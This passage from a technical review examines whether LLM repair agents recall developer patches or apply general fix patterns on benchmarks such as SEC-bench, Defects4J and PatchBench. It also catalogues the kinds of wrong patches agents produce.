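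Nguyen and colleagues also wrote a simple program that took a piece of code and proposed a replacement, based mainly on how often other changes had made the same substitution. The program had no understanding of the bugs, but for bug fixes its first proposal matched the developer's edit more than 20% of the time, again ignoring local names and literals. This figure is not directly comparable with the 25% of whole patches on SEC-bench, because the edits were mostly small ones at known locations. Still, it shows that a good deal of what developers write in a fix can be predicted from other people's fixes.

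Both studies count how often a fragment or edit occurs anywhere, but Bayes' rule requires the probability that a competent programmer would write it in this particular function. The surrounding code can make that probability much higher than the overall frequency. A comparison of `*tag_11_contents_size` with `max_contents_bytes` may occur in no other project, but it is the natural check to write in the eCryptfs parser, where both variables are available.

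### Which parts of a patch carry evidence

A match on a common pattern, nearby variables or the project's usual error code is weak evidence that the model recalled the patch. These details also tend to occur together. A model that picks the same check will probably pick the same error code, so counting them as separate coincidences overstates the evidence.

The location of the edit is harder to judge. If the function that needs fixing appears in the crash trace, almost any agent will look there. In the mruby case, the developers' fix was in the compiler, far from the crash in the virtual machine. There would be more reason to suspect recall if an agent edited the compiler straight away, without reading any code that connects the two, but not if it first traced the bad argument count back to its origin.

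Matches in arbitrary details, such as the wording of a long message or a freely chosen limit, are the strongest evidence that a model recalled the developer's patch. DiffBLEU's tokenizer removes comments and hides literals, so it discards much of this information. That makes sense for judging whether two repairs are alike, but a test for recall should examine those details.

If an agent's patch repeats unrelated changes from the developer's patch, that would also suggest recall, because an agent that is only trying to stop a crash has little reason to make them. Even then, the model may have learned the changes from a backport or fork rather than the original patch. Ken Liu and colleagues found that models can complete a text word for word after training only on near-copies of it.

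### When a patch does not match

A lack of close matches can mislead in the opposite direction. Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRepair*, tested their own repair system, built on GPT-5.2, on the same 300 SEC-bench tasks. It submitted 298 patches, and none was identical to the developer's. They also calculated a line similarity, where L_g and L_r are the sets of lines that the generated patch and the developer patch changed:

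```
similarity = |L_g ∩ L_r| / |L_g ∪ L_r|
```

The average was 0.12, and only two patches reached 0.70. The same measure averaged 0.58 for the files that each patch changed, so the system often worked in the same files as the developers. Fu and colleagues conclude that the system writes new repairs rather than reproducing memorized ones.

None of the 298 patches matched the developer's exactly, so the true rate of word-for-word copying is probably below about 1%. The limit this puts on recall depends on how often a recalled patch comes out unchanged. If half do, the system recalled at most about 2% of the patches, but if only 5% do, it could have recalled up to about 20%. It is plausible that few come out unchanged, because an agent can easily add a comment, rename a variable or revise its patch after a test.

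Line similarity is nearly as easy to lower. Suppose a model reproduces the six lines that fixed eCryptfs from memory, but leaves out `unlikely` and rewrites the message. The repair is the same, but three lines have changed, so the two patches share 3 of 9 distinct lines and score 0.33.

Long patches also score low because their extra lines count against them. The successful patches from Fu and colleagues' system changed a median of 32 lines. If a developer's patch has ten lines and the agent's 32 lines include all of them, the score is 10/32, or 0.31. Agents often add code that the developers did not need. *MemRepair* reports an average of 17 changed lines on SEC-bench, compared with the developers' 10.5, and attributes the difference to extra guards such as redundant null checks.

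The two studies reach nearly opposite conclusions on the same tasks. One used a measure that ignores wording, while the other used measures that depend on it, and they also used different models and agents. Scoring both sets of patches with both methods would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, but not where any patch came from.

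## Experiments that try to tell recall from the use of a pattern

A similarity score such as DiffBLEU describes a finished patch, which a model could have produced in several ways. Other researchers alter the test and measure how a model's success rate changes. They remove tasks whose patches the model has probably seen, rewrite the faulty code, point the model to the wrong line, or use flaws newer than the model.

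Predicting how three simplified models would behave makes the results easier to interpret. The first can only reproduce memorised patches. The second identifies the type of flaw and applies the usual fix pattern, without finding why this particular program goes wrong. The third traces the unsafe behaviour to its root cause and repairs that.

| Change to the test | Recalls patches | Applies patterns | Traces root causes |
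|---|---|---|---|
| Remove tasks with exposed patches | Solves almost none of the rest | Same success at equal difficulty | Same success at equal difficulty |
| Rewrite the code but keep its behaviour | Fails if its memory depends on the wording | Same success if it still recognises the flaw | Same success |
| Change the code so that the old patch is wrong | Repeats the old patch | Fits the usual pattern to the new code, rightly or wrongly | Writes a different repair |
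| Mark the wrong line | Ignores the mark | May add the usual check at the mark, or look elsewhere | Finds the fault and ignores the mark |
| Use flaws fixed after the training cutoff | Fails, unless a copy was public earlier | Succeeds on familiar kinds of flaw | Succeeds |

Pattern application and root-cause analysis give similar results in most rows, so these experiments mainly test whether a model depends on recall. They can also miss recall when the model could have solved the task without it, because that model would do just as well on unseen tasks.

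### Filtering out tasks with the help of rare text

A simple test for exposure is to give a model part of a known file and see whether it can continue the text. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, checked whether models predicted the next five tokens exactly. On Defects4J, a widely used collection of Java bugs, the older model CodeGen-Multi got 82% of these sequences right. It also completed one repaired function word for word, including the comments. The newer Llama 3.1 showed only limited signs of memorization.

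But models also did fairly well on projects from 2024 that they had probably never seen, averaging 47% for Java and 48% for Python. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to common coding patterns. Exact prediction is therefore good evidence that a model has seen the text only when the text is hard to guess.

Wu and colleagues' BenchChecker system looks for snippets that repeat within a project, since repetition makes memorization more likely. It then prompts the model being tested for a single word that few other projects contain and that a small reference model predicts poorly from the preceding code. These two conditions rule out common code such as null checks.

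If the model gets k of n words right, the system calculates how often a model would do at least that well on a project it had never seen:

```
p = sum over i from k to n of   C(n, i) · P0^i · (1 - P0)^(n - i)
```

P0 is the chance of a correct answer on an unseen project. If it is 10%, a model will get at least five of 20 words right only about 4% of the time. In practice, the system gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words. In a test on StarCoder, an open model, allowing common words raised the false alarm rate from zero to 49%, and allowing predictable ones raised it to 32%.

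This probe shows that a project was in the training data, but not whether the patch was. A separate step checks whether the project's code at the training cutoff contained code equivalent to the developer patch. It compares the two and, if necessary, runs the benchmark's tests, without querying the model.

Wu and colleagues checked the whole procedure on three open models whose training data is public. The area under the curve (AUC) was around 0.9, meaning that a randomly chosen task with an exposed patch scored higher than a randomly chosen task without one about 90% of the time. Older methods, which rely on the probabilities a model assigns to the text, did about as well as chance.

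The 0.9 figure measures how well the system detects exposure, not recall. The probe found every project from both benchmarks in the training data of every commercial model the team tested. Whether a task counted as seen therefore depended on the cutoff date and the code's history, not on the models' answers.

### Does difficulty explain the lower scores?

Evidence of recall has to come from the scores. Filtering SWE-bench Verified lowered scores by 42.5% for models from 2023 but only 5.2% for models from 2025, partly because the remaining tasks were harder. The percentages below, calculated from the published counts, compare seen and unseen tasks of equal difficulty for the best entry using GPT-4 and the leading entry of 2025.

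| Time a programmer needs | GPT-4 (2023), seen | GPT-4, unseen | Leading entry (2025), seen | Leading entry, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 29% | 88% | 84% |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 19% | 7% | 78% | 80% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 0% | 0% | 59% | 36% |

GPT-4 did much better on seen tasks than on unseen ones even within a difficulty level, so the mix of tasks does not explain most of its drop. For the 2025 entry, the gap is small or absent on the easier tasks, which make up about nine-tenths of the benchmark. Chance could easily produce the larger gap on the hardest tasks in the table, since there are only 17 seen and 25 unseen tasks at that level.

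The GPT-4 gap could also come from differences in how well the training data covered the surrounding code. A patch usually counts as unseen because developers later rewrote or removed the code it changed. The code around it had probably changed too by the training cutoff, so the training data may have covered the whole file less well. Extensive training on a project's code could help a model fix a bug even if the model can't recall the patch.

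Exposure did not decline along with the effect. This method classified the patches for 368 of the 500 tasks as seen by GPT-4, and 326 as seen by the 2025 entry. Newer models seem to depend less on having seen the patches, presumably because they can write more of them unaided, but they may still use remembered patches just as often.

The decline also depends on the benchmark. On the Java tasks of Multi-SWE-bench, models released in 2025 lost 19% to 56% of their score after filtering. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 28.9% to 20.7%. If it had kept its success rate at each difficulty level, it would have scored 28.1% on the remaining tasks, so changes in labelled difficulty explain very little of the drop. Only 58 tasks remained, though, and none of these benchmarks consists of security flaws.

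### Rewriting the faulty code

Researchers can also make familiar tasks look unfamiliar instead of removing them. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Defects4J in which researchers heavily altered the buggy code and checked whether models still wrote the original patch. Older models such as GPT-3.5 mostly did, even after changes that should have ruled out that patch.

If a model writes the old patch for altered code that gives no reason to write it, that is strong evidence of recall, because a model that applies patterns or traces root causes would base its patch on the new code. The evidence is much weaker if the old patch still makes sense. For example, adding a missing null check would still be the natural repair even if all the code around it were altered.

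In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026), De Koning, Asgari and colleagues rewrote faulty code without changing its behaviour. They renamed functions and variables, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, nested `else if` branches, and swapped operands, so that `a > b` became `b < a`. They gave seven models the faulty function with a failing test and its error trace. Each model made ten attempts to repair the original code and ten to repair the rewritten code.

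They used Defects4J and the newer GitBug-Java, which contains bugs from January to October 2023. These are the success rates for some of the models:

| Model | Defects4J, original | Defects4J, rewritten | GitBug-Java, original | GitBug-Java, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 61.9% | 50.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.2% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 46.7% |
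| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 19.1% | – | – |
| StarCoder2 7B | 13.9% | 6.1% | – | – |

Recall could explain the contrast between the benchmarks. Models may have memorized fixes for famous old bugs in their original wording but remembered little about the newer bugs, so rewriting the newer code had little recall to disrupt. In one extreme case, Claude fixed a Defects4J bug in all ten attempts on the original code and in none on the rewritten code.

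The comparison with GitBug-Java is weak, however. It covers only 37 bugs for Claude, 17 for GPT-4o and 15 for GPT-4o-mini. The three models' training cutoffs are in October or November 2023, so their training data could include those fixes too, though probably in fewer copies.

The way De Koning and colleagues selected bugs also inflates the drops. They counted only bugs that a model fixed at least once in ten attempts at the original code. This leaves out bugs the model could fix but missed all ten times by chance, so the measured success rate on the original code is too high. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 5% on every bug, in both the original and the rewritten code. The bugs it fixes at least once will average 12.5% on the original code but only 5% on the rewritten code, a drop of 7.5 points even though rewriting had no effect. StarCoder2's measured drop was 7.8 points. The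 bias should be much smaller for a model like Claude, which fixes most of its counted bugs reliably.

A further possibility is that rewriting simply confuses the models. To investigate, the researchers measured how familiar the code was to the four open models, using negative log-likelihood:

```
NLL(x_i) = -log P(x_i | all tokens before x_i)
```

The value is low when a model assigns the next token a high probability. A low average over a file suggests that the model has seen the file or something like it. The researchers sorted the bugs into five groups by this average. All four models had their largest drop in the most familiar group, as would be expected if they were relying on recall. But in three of the four, the drop grew again in the least familiar group, where there was presumably little to recall. De Koning and colleagues attribute this second rise to brittleness, meaning that the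 model's predictions are uncertain and small changes easily disrupt them. Brittleness might also account for part of the drop on familiar code.

A whole-file average also cannot separate knowledge of the fix from knowledge of the project, because a short patch hardly affects it. *Model See Model Do* (2026) uses a more precise design that checks separately whether the buggy and the fixed versions of the code appear in The Stack v2, a public collection of training code.

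### Rewritten and artificial vulnerabilities

In *Rethinking the Capability of Fine-Tuned Language Models for Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Han, Kwak and colleagues (2026) rewrote vulnerable C and C++ code to test older, specialized models given extra training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. One of them, VulRepair, exactly reproduced the developer patch in 18.3% of cases with the original code and in 12.0% after the researchers replaced the names of function parameters with random ones.

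VulRepair may have tied its fixes to particular names, but some of the fall looks like brittleness. Inserting a comment lowered the figure to 14.7%, although a comment changes neither the program nor the names. VulRepair's training data contained no comments, so any comment was unfamiliar input. Such brittleness could affect remembered patches and general patterns alike.

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) varied the flaw itself, using 15 real flaws from Vul4J, a collection of Java vulnerabilities, and 41 artificial variants. Earlier researchers had made the variants by having a small language model change repaired functions, then keeping the roughly 4% of results that failed the same security tests in the same way as the original flaw.

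One of the real flaws (CVE-2018-1000850) let an attacker reach restricted directories by putting `..` into a web address. The developers' repair checks the finished address for such sequences. The artificial variant has the same check but applies it to the parameter's name, so it misses the attack. Fourteen models each had one attempt per flaw and were given only the vulnerable function. They repaired the real flaws more often than the variants.

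The developers' version of the function fixes both forms of the flaw, so a model that remembered it should do well on the variants too. This result therefore doesn't clearly show that the models remembered the real patches. The variants may be harder for a model that relies on patterns, because the usual check already seems to be present.

The two sets are also poorly matched. Four of the 15 real flaws account for 28 of the 41 variants. If those four are harder than the rest even in their original form, the success rate on the variants will be lower for that reason alone. A fair comparison would give each original flaw the same weight.

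### Pointing to the wrong line

Camporese and Massacci propose testing a model by giving it the wrong location for the flaw. They would mark the vulnerable line, move the mark by up to eight lines, and count how many correct patches the model still writes. They call a model that only reproduces known patches a "cheater" and one that works from the information it receives "ideal". With the mark in the wrong place, an ideal model should rarely find the right fix, while a cheater should still write the one it memorized.

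They illustrate the idea with GPT-3.5 and a nine-line Java function called `toFloatArray`. The function loops through a list, copies its numbers into a new array, and returns the array. Line 6 converts each item with `((COSNumber)getObject( i )).floatValue()`, which works only if every item is a number.

When the researchers marked line 2, which contains only an opening bracket, GPT-3.5 still produced the developers' fix. They question whether this would be likely without memorization.

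In this case, it seems quite likely that a competent programmer could write the same fix as the developers. The function is short and contains only one conversion from a general object to a number. A programmer who was told that the bracket is vulnerable would assume a mistake and look for the real problem nearby. Checking an object's type before converting it is a standard remedy.

When the mark was on line 8, the `return` statement, GPT-3.5 followed it and wrote a wrong patch. It objected to returning a reference to an internal array, even though the function had just created that array. Camporese and Massacci expect such a difference, predicting that a cheater will continue with the known fix if the mark comes before the flaw but may do badly if the mark comes after it. A simpler explanation is that a flaw could plausibly be in a `return` statement but not in a bracket.

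The full study would use statistical tests of equivalence. An ordinary significance test looks for evidence that two conditions differ, and failing to find a difference does not prove that they are the same. An equivalence test looks for evidence that any difference is smaller than a chosen margin, as when a manufacturer shows that a generic drug works as well as the branded one. If models rely on memory, the researchers expect equivalent results for:

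- prompts that name the type of vulnerability and prompts that mention only a security defect
- prompts that mark the vulnerable line and prompts that give only the function
- marks that are wrong by one or two lines and marks that are wrong by four or eight

But equivalent results with small and large errors in the mark would not be specific to recall. A model that recalls the patch would ignore both kinds of error, but a model that reads code well would also reject both after reading a short function, and a model that follows every hint would fail with both. The number of correct patches would distinguish the last model from the other two, but it would not separate recall from skill.

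Long functions with several plausible faults would make the test more informative, because a bad hint would be harder to reject just by reading the code. Unusual developer fixes would also help, because a model that ignored the mark and still reproduced an arbitrary constant would very probably be recalling the patch. The paper is a study plan and reports only one outcome, the `toFloatArray` example.

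### Testing on patches outside the training data

Researchers can avoid many of these ambiguities by testing on patches that the model has never seen. This should be easy when they train the model themselves, but Han and colleagues found that earlier work had failed to do it. The data for VulRepair and a similar model, VulMaster, were security patches divided at random into training and test sets. A single commit often repairs several functions in nearly the same way, so one function could end up in the training set and a very similar one in the test set.

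VulRepair reproduced 295 developer patches exactly, and 253 of them came from a commit that also appeared in the training data. VulMaster reproduced 330 exactly, and 291 of them came from such a commit. These numbers cover only the successes, so to judge how much the overlap helped, we would also need to know how many of the failed cases had a near-duplicate in the training data.

Han and colleagues then split the data by date, so that every training patch was older than every test patch, and trained the models again. The sets stayed the same size.

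| Model | Exact matches, random split | Exact matches, split by date |
|---|---|---|
| VulRepair | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| VulMaster | 20.5% | 5.2% |

Both models lost about three-quarters of their exact matches, which is strong evidence that closely related patches in the training data had inflated the scores. It is less clear how much repair ability the models lacked, for two reasons.

Splitting the data by date changes more than the overlap between training and test patches. The newer test patches may also come from different projects or fix different kinds of flaw. A fairer control would keep the same test patches and remove only their near-duplicates from the training data.

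Second, an exact match requires the developers' wording. In one case (CVE-2016-9560), the developer patch used a constant called `JPC_MAXBANDS`, which is defined in another file. VulMaster wrote the number 128 instead, which Han and colleagues consider reasonable given its input. A near-duplicate in the training data could supply such a name without making the repair any safer. When the researchers ran security and functional tests on 70 vulnerabilities, they counted 131 correct patches from three models, and only four of those patches matched the developers' exactly.

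A near-twin also differs from the test patch, so a model that adapts one has learned from a single, very similar example of the fix pattern. A model that repairs one eCryptfs packet parser after seeing the patch for the other does much the same. The random split therefore tested how well the models could reuse close examples, but the papers that used it reported the scores as general repair ability.

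### Flaws fixed after a model's release

Outsiders cannot split the training data of a commercial model, but they can wait for new flaws and test the model on those. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Well Begun is Half Done* with LoopRepair, a repair system built on GPT-4o-mini. LoopRepair asks the model for several patches, tests them, and sends the most promising failed patch back for another attempt. In the main experiment, it produced patches that stopped the PoC for 27 of 40 known C and C++ flaws, and human reviewers judged 15 of these patches correct.

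To check for data leakage, Ye and colleagues found five flaws in Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, that developers fixed after the model's release. They report that LoopRepair outperformed three other systems and conclude that leakage does not significantly affect LoopRepair.

The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. LoopRepair repaired at most four of the five new flaws. Even four successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%, which includes both the 67.5% from the main experiment and much lower rates. The new flaws also come from a single project in a different language, and the researchers had no developer patches for them, so they could check only whether a patch stopped the PoC.

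Beating the other systems is also little evidence about recall, because they all used GPT-4o-mini and could draw on any patch it had memorized. The test does show that the successful repairs cannot have come from the developers' later patches, which did not exist when the model was trained.

A project created after a model's training cutoff can still contain older code. Wu and colleagues applied their rare-text probe to 580 projects created in late 2023, after the reported cutoffs of the three models they tested. Between 12% and 14% of the projects showed signs of having been in the training data, although a threshold of p < 0.05 should flag at most about 5% by chance. One flagged project was a collection of several Java teaching projects, and similar code had been on GitHub since 2018. A security flaw that looks new could also be an old one in copied code, with a patch that has been public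 for years. Testers should therefore check the date of the fix and search for earlier copies of the vulnerable function.

### Why the fix pattern remains available

A model that passed perfect versions of all these tests, on thousands of new flaws with no earlier copies, would have shown that it does not need the developer patches. It could still have passed by applying only familiar patterns.

Only a model trained without any examples of a fix pattern would lack that pattern. Filtering out a patch the model has seen still leaves thousands of similar fixes in its training data. A new out-of-bounds write usually needs a fix that programmers were already teaching before the model's training cutoff. Renaming a variable or rewriting a loop does not change which check the code needs, and a model can still recognise a familiar flaw when the mark is on the wrong line, a few lines away.

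The 27 LoopRepair patches that stopped the PoC followed a simple pattern. Of these, 23 added an `if` block and the other four added a check to an existing condition. The prompts included two example repairs for the same class of weakness, so the model did not have to recall what such repairs look like. Ye and colleagues used the same settings for the five new flaws.

Some of these checks were inadequate. A correct fix for CVE-2017-7600, a flaw in the image library LibTIFF, had to reject values too large for a 32-bit integer. LoopRepair's patch only checked whether a pointer was null, which stopped the available PoC but did not enforce the limit. If the flaw had been new, the patch would still have passed the test and counted as a successful repair without recall.

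A test that separates pattern application from root-cause analysis needs flaws for which the usual fix is wrong, as it was in tpm2-tss. Researchers could build pairs of programs that crash in the same way, where one should reject the input and the other needs a larger table to handle valid input. A model that always adds the usual check would fix the first program but make the second reject valid input. The tests would have to include that input, because otherwise both patches would pass.

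## How well models apply known fix patterns to unfamiliar code

A model that could only repeat memorized patches would gain little from seeing how other projects fixed other flaws. To test whether such examples help, Liu and colleagues set aside 291 C and C++ flaws from 75 repositories. They gave these to GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model, and to three models with public weights: gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-4.5-Air.

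Each model saw the vulnerable functions, but no description of the flaw and no hint about which lines to change. It wrote a repair plan first and then the corrected code. Except in a baseline without examples, the prompt also contained three fixes from a pool of 5,642 patches. Each fix showed a function before its repair and the change that repaired it. For each target, the researchers excluded its own patch and any backports. They chose the three fixes in one of four ways:

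- at random
- by similarity, taking patches whose changes most resembled the developer patch for the target
- by requirement, which also ranks patches by similarity but takes them only from the three repair categories most common for the security requirement that the target violates
- by review, taking patches screened for the same fix pattern as the developer patch and filling any gaps with related ones

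A target counted as repaired if at least one of three attempts succeeded. These are averages over the four models:

| Examples in the prompt | Easy (111) | Medium (107) | Hard (73) | All (291) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 33.9% | 25.0% | 37.9% |
| Random | 49.2% | 31.5% | 26.0% | 36.9% |
| By similarity | 69.1% | 41.8% | 29.8% | 49.2% |
| By requirement | 65.5% | 42.8% | 30.8% | 48.5% |
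| By review | 71.6% | 55.6% | 36.3% | 56.9% |

Random examples did not help, so the benefit came from the content of the relevant ones. All four models did better with examples chosen by similarity or requirement than with random ones. GLM-4.5-Air, the weakest model, scored 20.4% with random examples and 36.8% with similar ones, while GPT-6 Luna gained about 8 points.

The gains shrink as the repairs get harder. An easy target needs at most six changed lines in one place and no new names. A hard one involves several functions, more than 15 changed lines, four or more separate edits, or at least two new names. On the 73 hard targets, examples chosen by similarity or requirement led to about three or four more repairs per model than randomly chosen examples did, and chance could explain a difference that small.

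Projects often repeat their own code, so a model might have copied a fix from the same or a related project. When the researchers excluded examples from those projects, success fell by 3.5 points with similar examples and by 3.0 with examples chosen by requirement. Both kinds still beat random examples by more than 8 points, about 70% of their original lead. Patches from unrelated projects therefore produced most of the gain, which is good evidence that models can apply a fix pattern from one program to another.

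### Examples mostly help models notice the flaw

One target was in EQL, a Linux network driver. A function set two fields of an object and then copied the whole object to the user's program, including a 16-byte name field that it had never set and that could hold leftover kernel data. With random examples, GLM-4.5-Air added a check on the destination pointer, which did not fix the leak. The similar examples included a patch from LibVNCServer, a remote-desktop library, that cleared a message before sending it. With these examples, GLM-4.5-Air cleared the whole object first, as the kernel's developers had done. It made the same repair when the researchers excluded examples from Linux.

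GLM-4.5-Air could almost certainly already write code to clear a structure, since `memset` is one of the most basic functions in C. It had failed to identify that this program needed to clear one.

The scores for the repair plans support this explanation. Without examples, 33.2% of plans identified the unsafe operation and the protection it lacked, and 22.5% included every step of the repair. With similar examples, these figures rose to 47.0% and 31.8%. In all five conditions, the number of complete plans was about two-thirds of the number that identified the problem. If every complete plan also identified the problem, the examples helped models identify more flaws but hardly changed how often they planned a full repair for a flaw they had identified.

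Some fixes are specific to a project, and a patch from the same project can show a fix that general teaching would not cover. Wireshark's decoder for the PCP protocol allocated memory and never released it. When given random or similar examples, Qwen3.8-27B added checks on packet length and left the leak in place. The examples chosen by requirement included a fix that made another Wireshark decoder allocate its memory through `wmem_file_scope`, so that Wireshark would free it automatically. With these examples, Qwen3.8-27B also used `wmem_file_scope` and matched the developers' repair. A programmer who knows only the general rule that allocated memory must be released would not know about `wmem_file_scope`.

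In both cases the model's wrong patch added a check, the most common kind of repair in the C and C++ patches that Liu and colleagues studied.

### How much the setup helped the models

The researchers searched for similar patches using the target's developer patch, which does not exist for a new flaw, so the examples contained hints about the answer. In a more realistic version, they searched with a preliminary fix written by the model. Success was then 41.6% with similar examples and 43.2% with examples chosen by violated requirement, compared with 37.9% without examples. Even these figures are probably somewhat high, because the model received hints about which lines to change when it wrote the preliminary fix, and the violated requirement came from the published description of the vulnerability.

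A review confirmed that, for every target, the pool contained at least one patch with the same fix pattern. The experiment therefore tests only how well models use a precedent when one exists.

GPT-6 Luna judged success by reading the code, and nobody compiled or ran the patches. A security expert who reviewed 60 of the accepted repairs found that 55 blocked the dangerous operation, but could confirm only 38 as also preserving legitimate behaviour. The expert was undecided on another 14, mostly because they needed to see more code. The true success rates are therefore probably lower than those in the table. The differences between the rows are more reliable, because Luna was not told which examples a model had seen, and the gains remained when two other models acted as judges.

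The targets come from public datasets, so the models may have trained on many of the developer patches. That could have raised the scores in every row, but it would not by itself make relevant examples better than random ones. A relevant example might still lead a model to recall the target's own patch, and this experiment does not rule that out.

### Success rates by type of flaw

Testing models on small exercises avoids most of the problem of recall, because these exercises presumably have no developer patch. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, assembled 21 short programs, each with one well-known flaw, and asked seven open-weight models to fix them. A repair counted as successful if one text-search pattern no longer found the insecure code and another found the expected replacement. Of 131 repairs, 77% met both conditions. The table combines versions of the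 same flaw in different languages.

| Flaw | Usual repair | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable random numbers | Use a cryptographic random source | 12 of 12 |
| SQL injection | Use a parameterized query | 27 of 28 |
| Server fetches any address a user supplies | Check the address | 4 of 5 |
| User input in a system command | Pass the input without a command shell | 10 of 13 |
| Passwords stored with MD5, a fast hash | Use a slow hash made for passwords | 13 of 21 |
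| User can reach files outside a directory | Check the final path | 6 of 13 |
| Site redirects visitors to any address | Check the destination | 0 of 3 |

Rashidi concludes that models are most reliable when one standard library function replaces the insecure code, and least reliable when they have to add a check. The SQL injection and random number results fit this conclusion well. The password results do not, because models failed 8 of 21 attempts even though that flaw has a standard replacement. Models also did well on the server that fetches any address, even though the fix requires an added check, but five attempts are very few.

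Lack of knowledge probably does not explain the password failures. When Rashidi asked models to write password storage from scratch, all of their code used a strong password hash. The text search may have missed some valid replacements, and models may also have removed MD5 without adding a proper hash. In 16% of all 131 repairs, the insecure pattern disappeared but the expected secure one did not appear. A text search cannot distinguish an unfamiliar but safe repair from one that stores the password unprotected.

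*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested a Gemini Flash model on 64 real flaws from the Java collection Vul4J, with five attempts at each. The paper gives the model's version as both 2.0 and 3.0. The prompt contained the vulnerable code and named the type of weakness. Of 319 patches, 24.8% stopped the exploit and passed the project's tests.

The success rate was 45% for infinite loops and 40% for XML external entity flaws, which let a malicious document make the program load outside files and are usually fixed by turning that feature off. The rate was 20% for access to files outside the permitted directory, 17% for cross-site scripting and 15% for permission flaws. None of the 40 patches for improper input validation worked, although 95% compiled.

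These results only partly support Rashidi's conclusion. Turning off external entities is a standard fix with a fairly high success rate. But infinite loops were repaired most often, even though no library function makes a loop end. Each of these classes contains only four to eight flaws, so a few easy ones could change the ranking.

Al-Maamari suggests that input validation is hard because each application has its own rules for valid input. A model can also learn little about what to fix from the label itself, because it covered almost every kind of violation in Liu and colleagues' data.

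Al-Maamari also argues that the low success rate makes memorization unlikely to explain the results. But some of the patches that worked could still have been recalled, since Vul4J has been public since 2022.

### A standard check in the wrong place

For the mruby flaw (CVE-2022-1276), the agent applied a familiar fix pattern to the wrong part of the program by adding a type check to the virtual machine.

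When a Ruby program assigns a new value to part of a string, that value counts as one of the arguments of the method that mruby calls. In the failing case, this brought the total to 15, the point at which the compiler should pack the arguments into an array:

```
positional arguments    13
keyword argument         1
assigned value           1
                        --
total                   15

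virtual machine:  15 arguments, so read them from an array
compiler:         13 positional arguments, limit 14, so build no array
```

The compiler should have used a limit of 13 because the keyword argument takes up an extra place. It set the limit to 13 earlier in the same function but then compared the count with 14. The developers corrected the comparison in `gen_assignment`. *CVE-2022-1276*, an entry in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, places that function in the compiler's `codegen.c`.

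The agent's check was wrong here because a call with 15 arguments is valid, and mruby should run it. In many other programs, the same kind of check would be a sensible repair.

To find the right repair, an agent has to learn that the argument count determines whether the virtual machine expects an array, and then look for the code that should have built the array. The crash trace doesn't show that code, because it is in the compiler, which had finished running before the crash.

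The developer patch had been public for years, so the model may well have been exposed to it, but the agent evidently did not use it to find the compiler.

### Stopping one crash and fixing the flaw

Shen and colleagues designed PatchBench to catch patches like this one, which pass when a test reruns only the original PoC. Its 213 tasks come from 32 projects and cover 16 types of weakness.

One of its two fuzzers follows the original PoC's path through the program and then departs from it at different branches, while the other explores more widely. In the median task, the first finds 33 additional inputs that trigger the flaw and the second finds 4. The patched program may reject these inputs or process them safely.

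The behaviour checks consist of the project's unit tests and a comparison with the reference version on harmless inputs. The output compared may be a decoded value, a generated file or a function's return value, depending on the program. The researchers run the reference version three times on each input and discard inputs whose output varies.

The reference patch is a better standard than the vulnerable program because a correct repair sometimes changes what the program does. For example, after the developers repaired mruby, it correctly ran a call that used to crash it.

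Across 11 agents, an average of 83.1% of patches stopped the original PoC, but agents solved only 45.3% of tasks. A solved task is one where the patch passed both the security and the behaviour checks. These are the results for four of the agents:

| Agent | Stops original PoC | Passes security checks | Passes behaviour checks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
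| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

Ranking agents by how often their patches stop the original proof of concept (PoC) can give the wrong order. GPT-5's patches stopped it far more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash's did, but GPT-5 solved slightly fewer tasks.

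Codex's most common failure was a patch that passed the security checks but changed the program's behaviour, which happened in 22.5% of tasks. In 11.7%, the patch preserved the behaviour but failed a security check, and in 6.6% it changed the behaviour and failed a security check. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's solved rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. There were 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved.

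The checks still accept some bad patches. When the researchers read the Codex patches that had passed, they found that 7.1% left the root cause partly unfixed. Excluding those would lower Codex's score to about 55%. There was less evidence that the checks reject good patches. Codex had 18 patches that failed only the output comparison, and manual review found that all 18 were wrong.

### Four kinds of wrong patch

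Shen and colleagues also read patches that stopped the original PoC but failed a later check, and found four recurring mistakes.

The most common failure of this kind was the symptom guard, which accounted for 41 of 81 for Codex, 47 of 87 for Claude Code and 39 of 72 for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged an array just before the line that overflowed it. This protected that array, but other inputs could carry the same bad values to different arrays. Enlarging a buffer is a standard fix, and it was the correct one in tpm2-tss, where the table was one entry too small.

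Some agents also changed code downstream of the root cause, which stopped every known crash but left the program producing wrong results. A loop in assimp, a library for 3D models, skipped invalid faces without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the model's layout and the number of faces the function returned.

A cruder mistake was to delete the code that crashed. Buttercup, a repair system from a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, did this in nDPI, which identifies network traffic. To prevent an overflow, it removed the whole block that extracts information from encrypted connections, and so removed a working feature. Deleting code can be the right fix in other cases, for example when a program frees the same memory twice.

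Shen and colleagues explain that when agents get a check wrong, it is usually so narrow that it covers little more than the PoC. Less often, agents added a check that was too broad and rejected valid input, as a textbook bounds check would in tpm2-tss.

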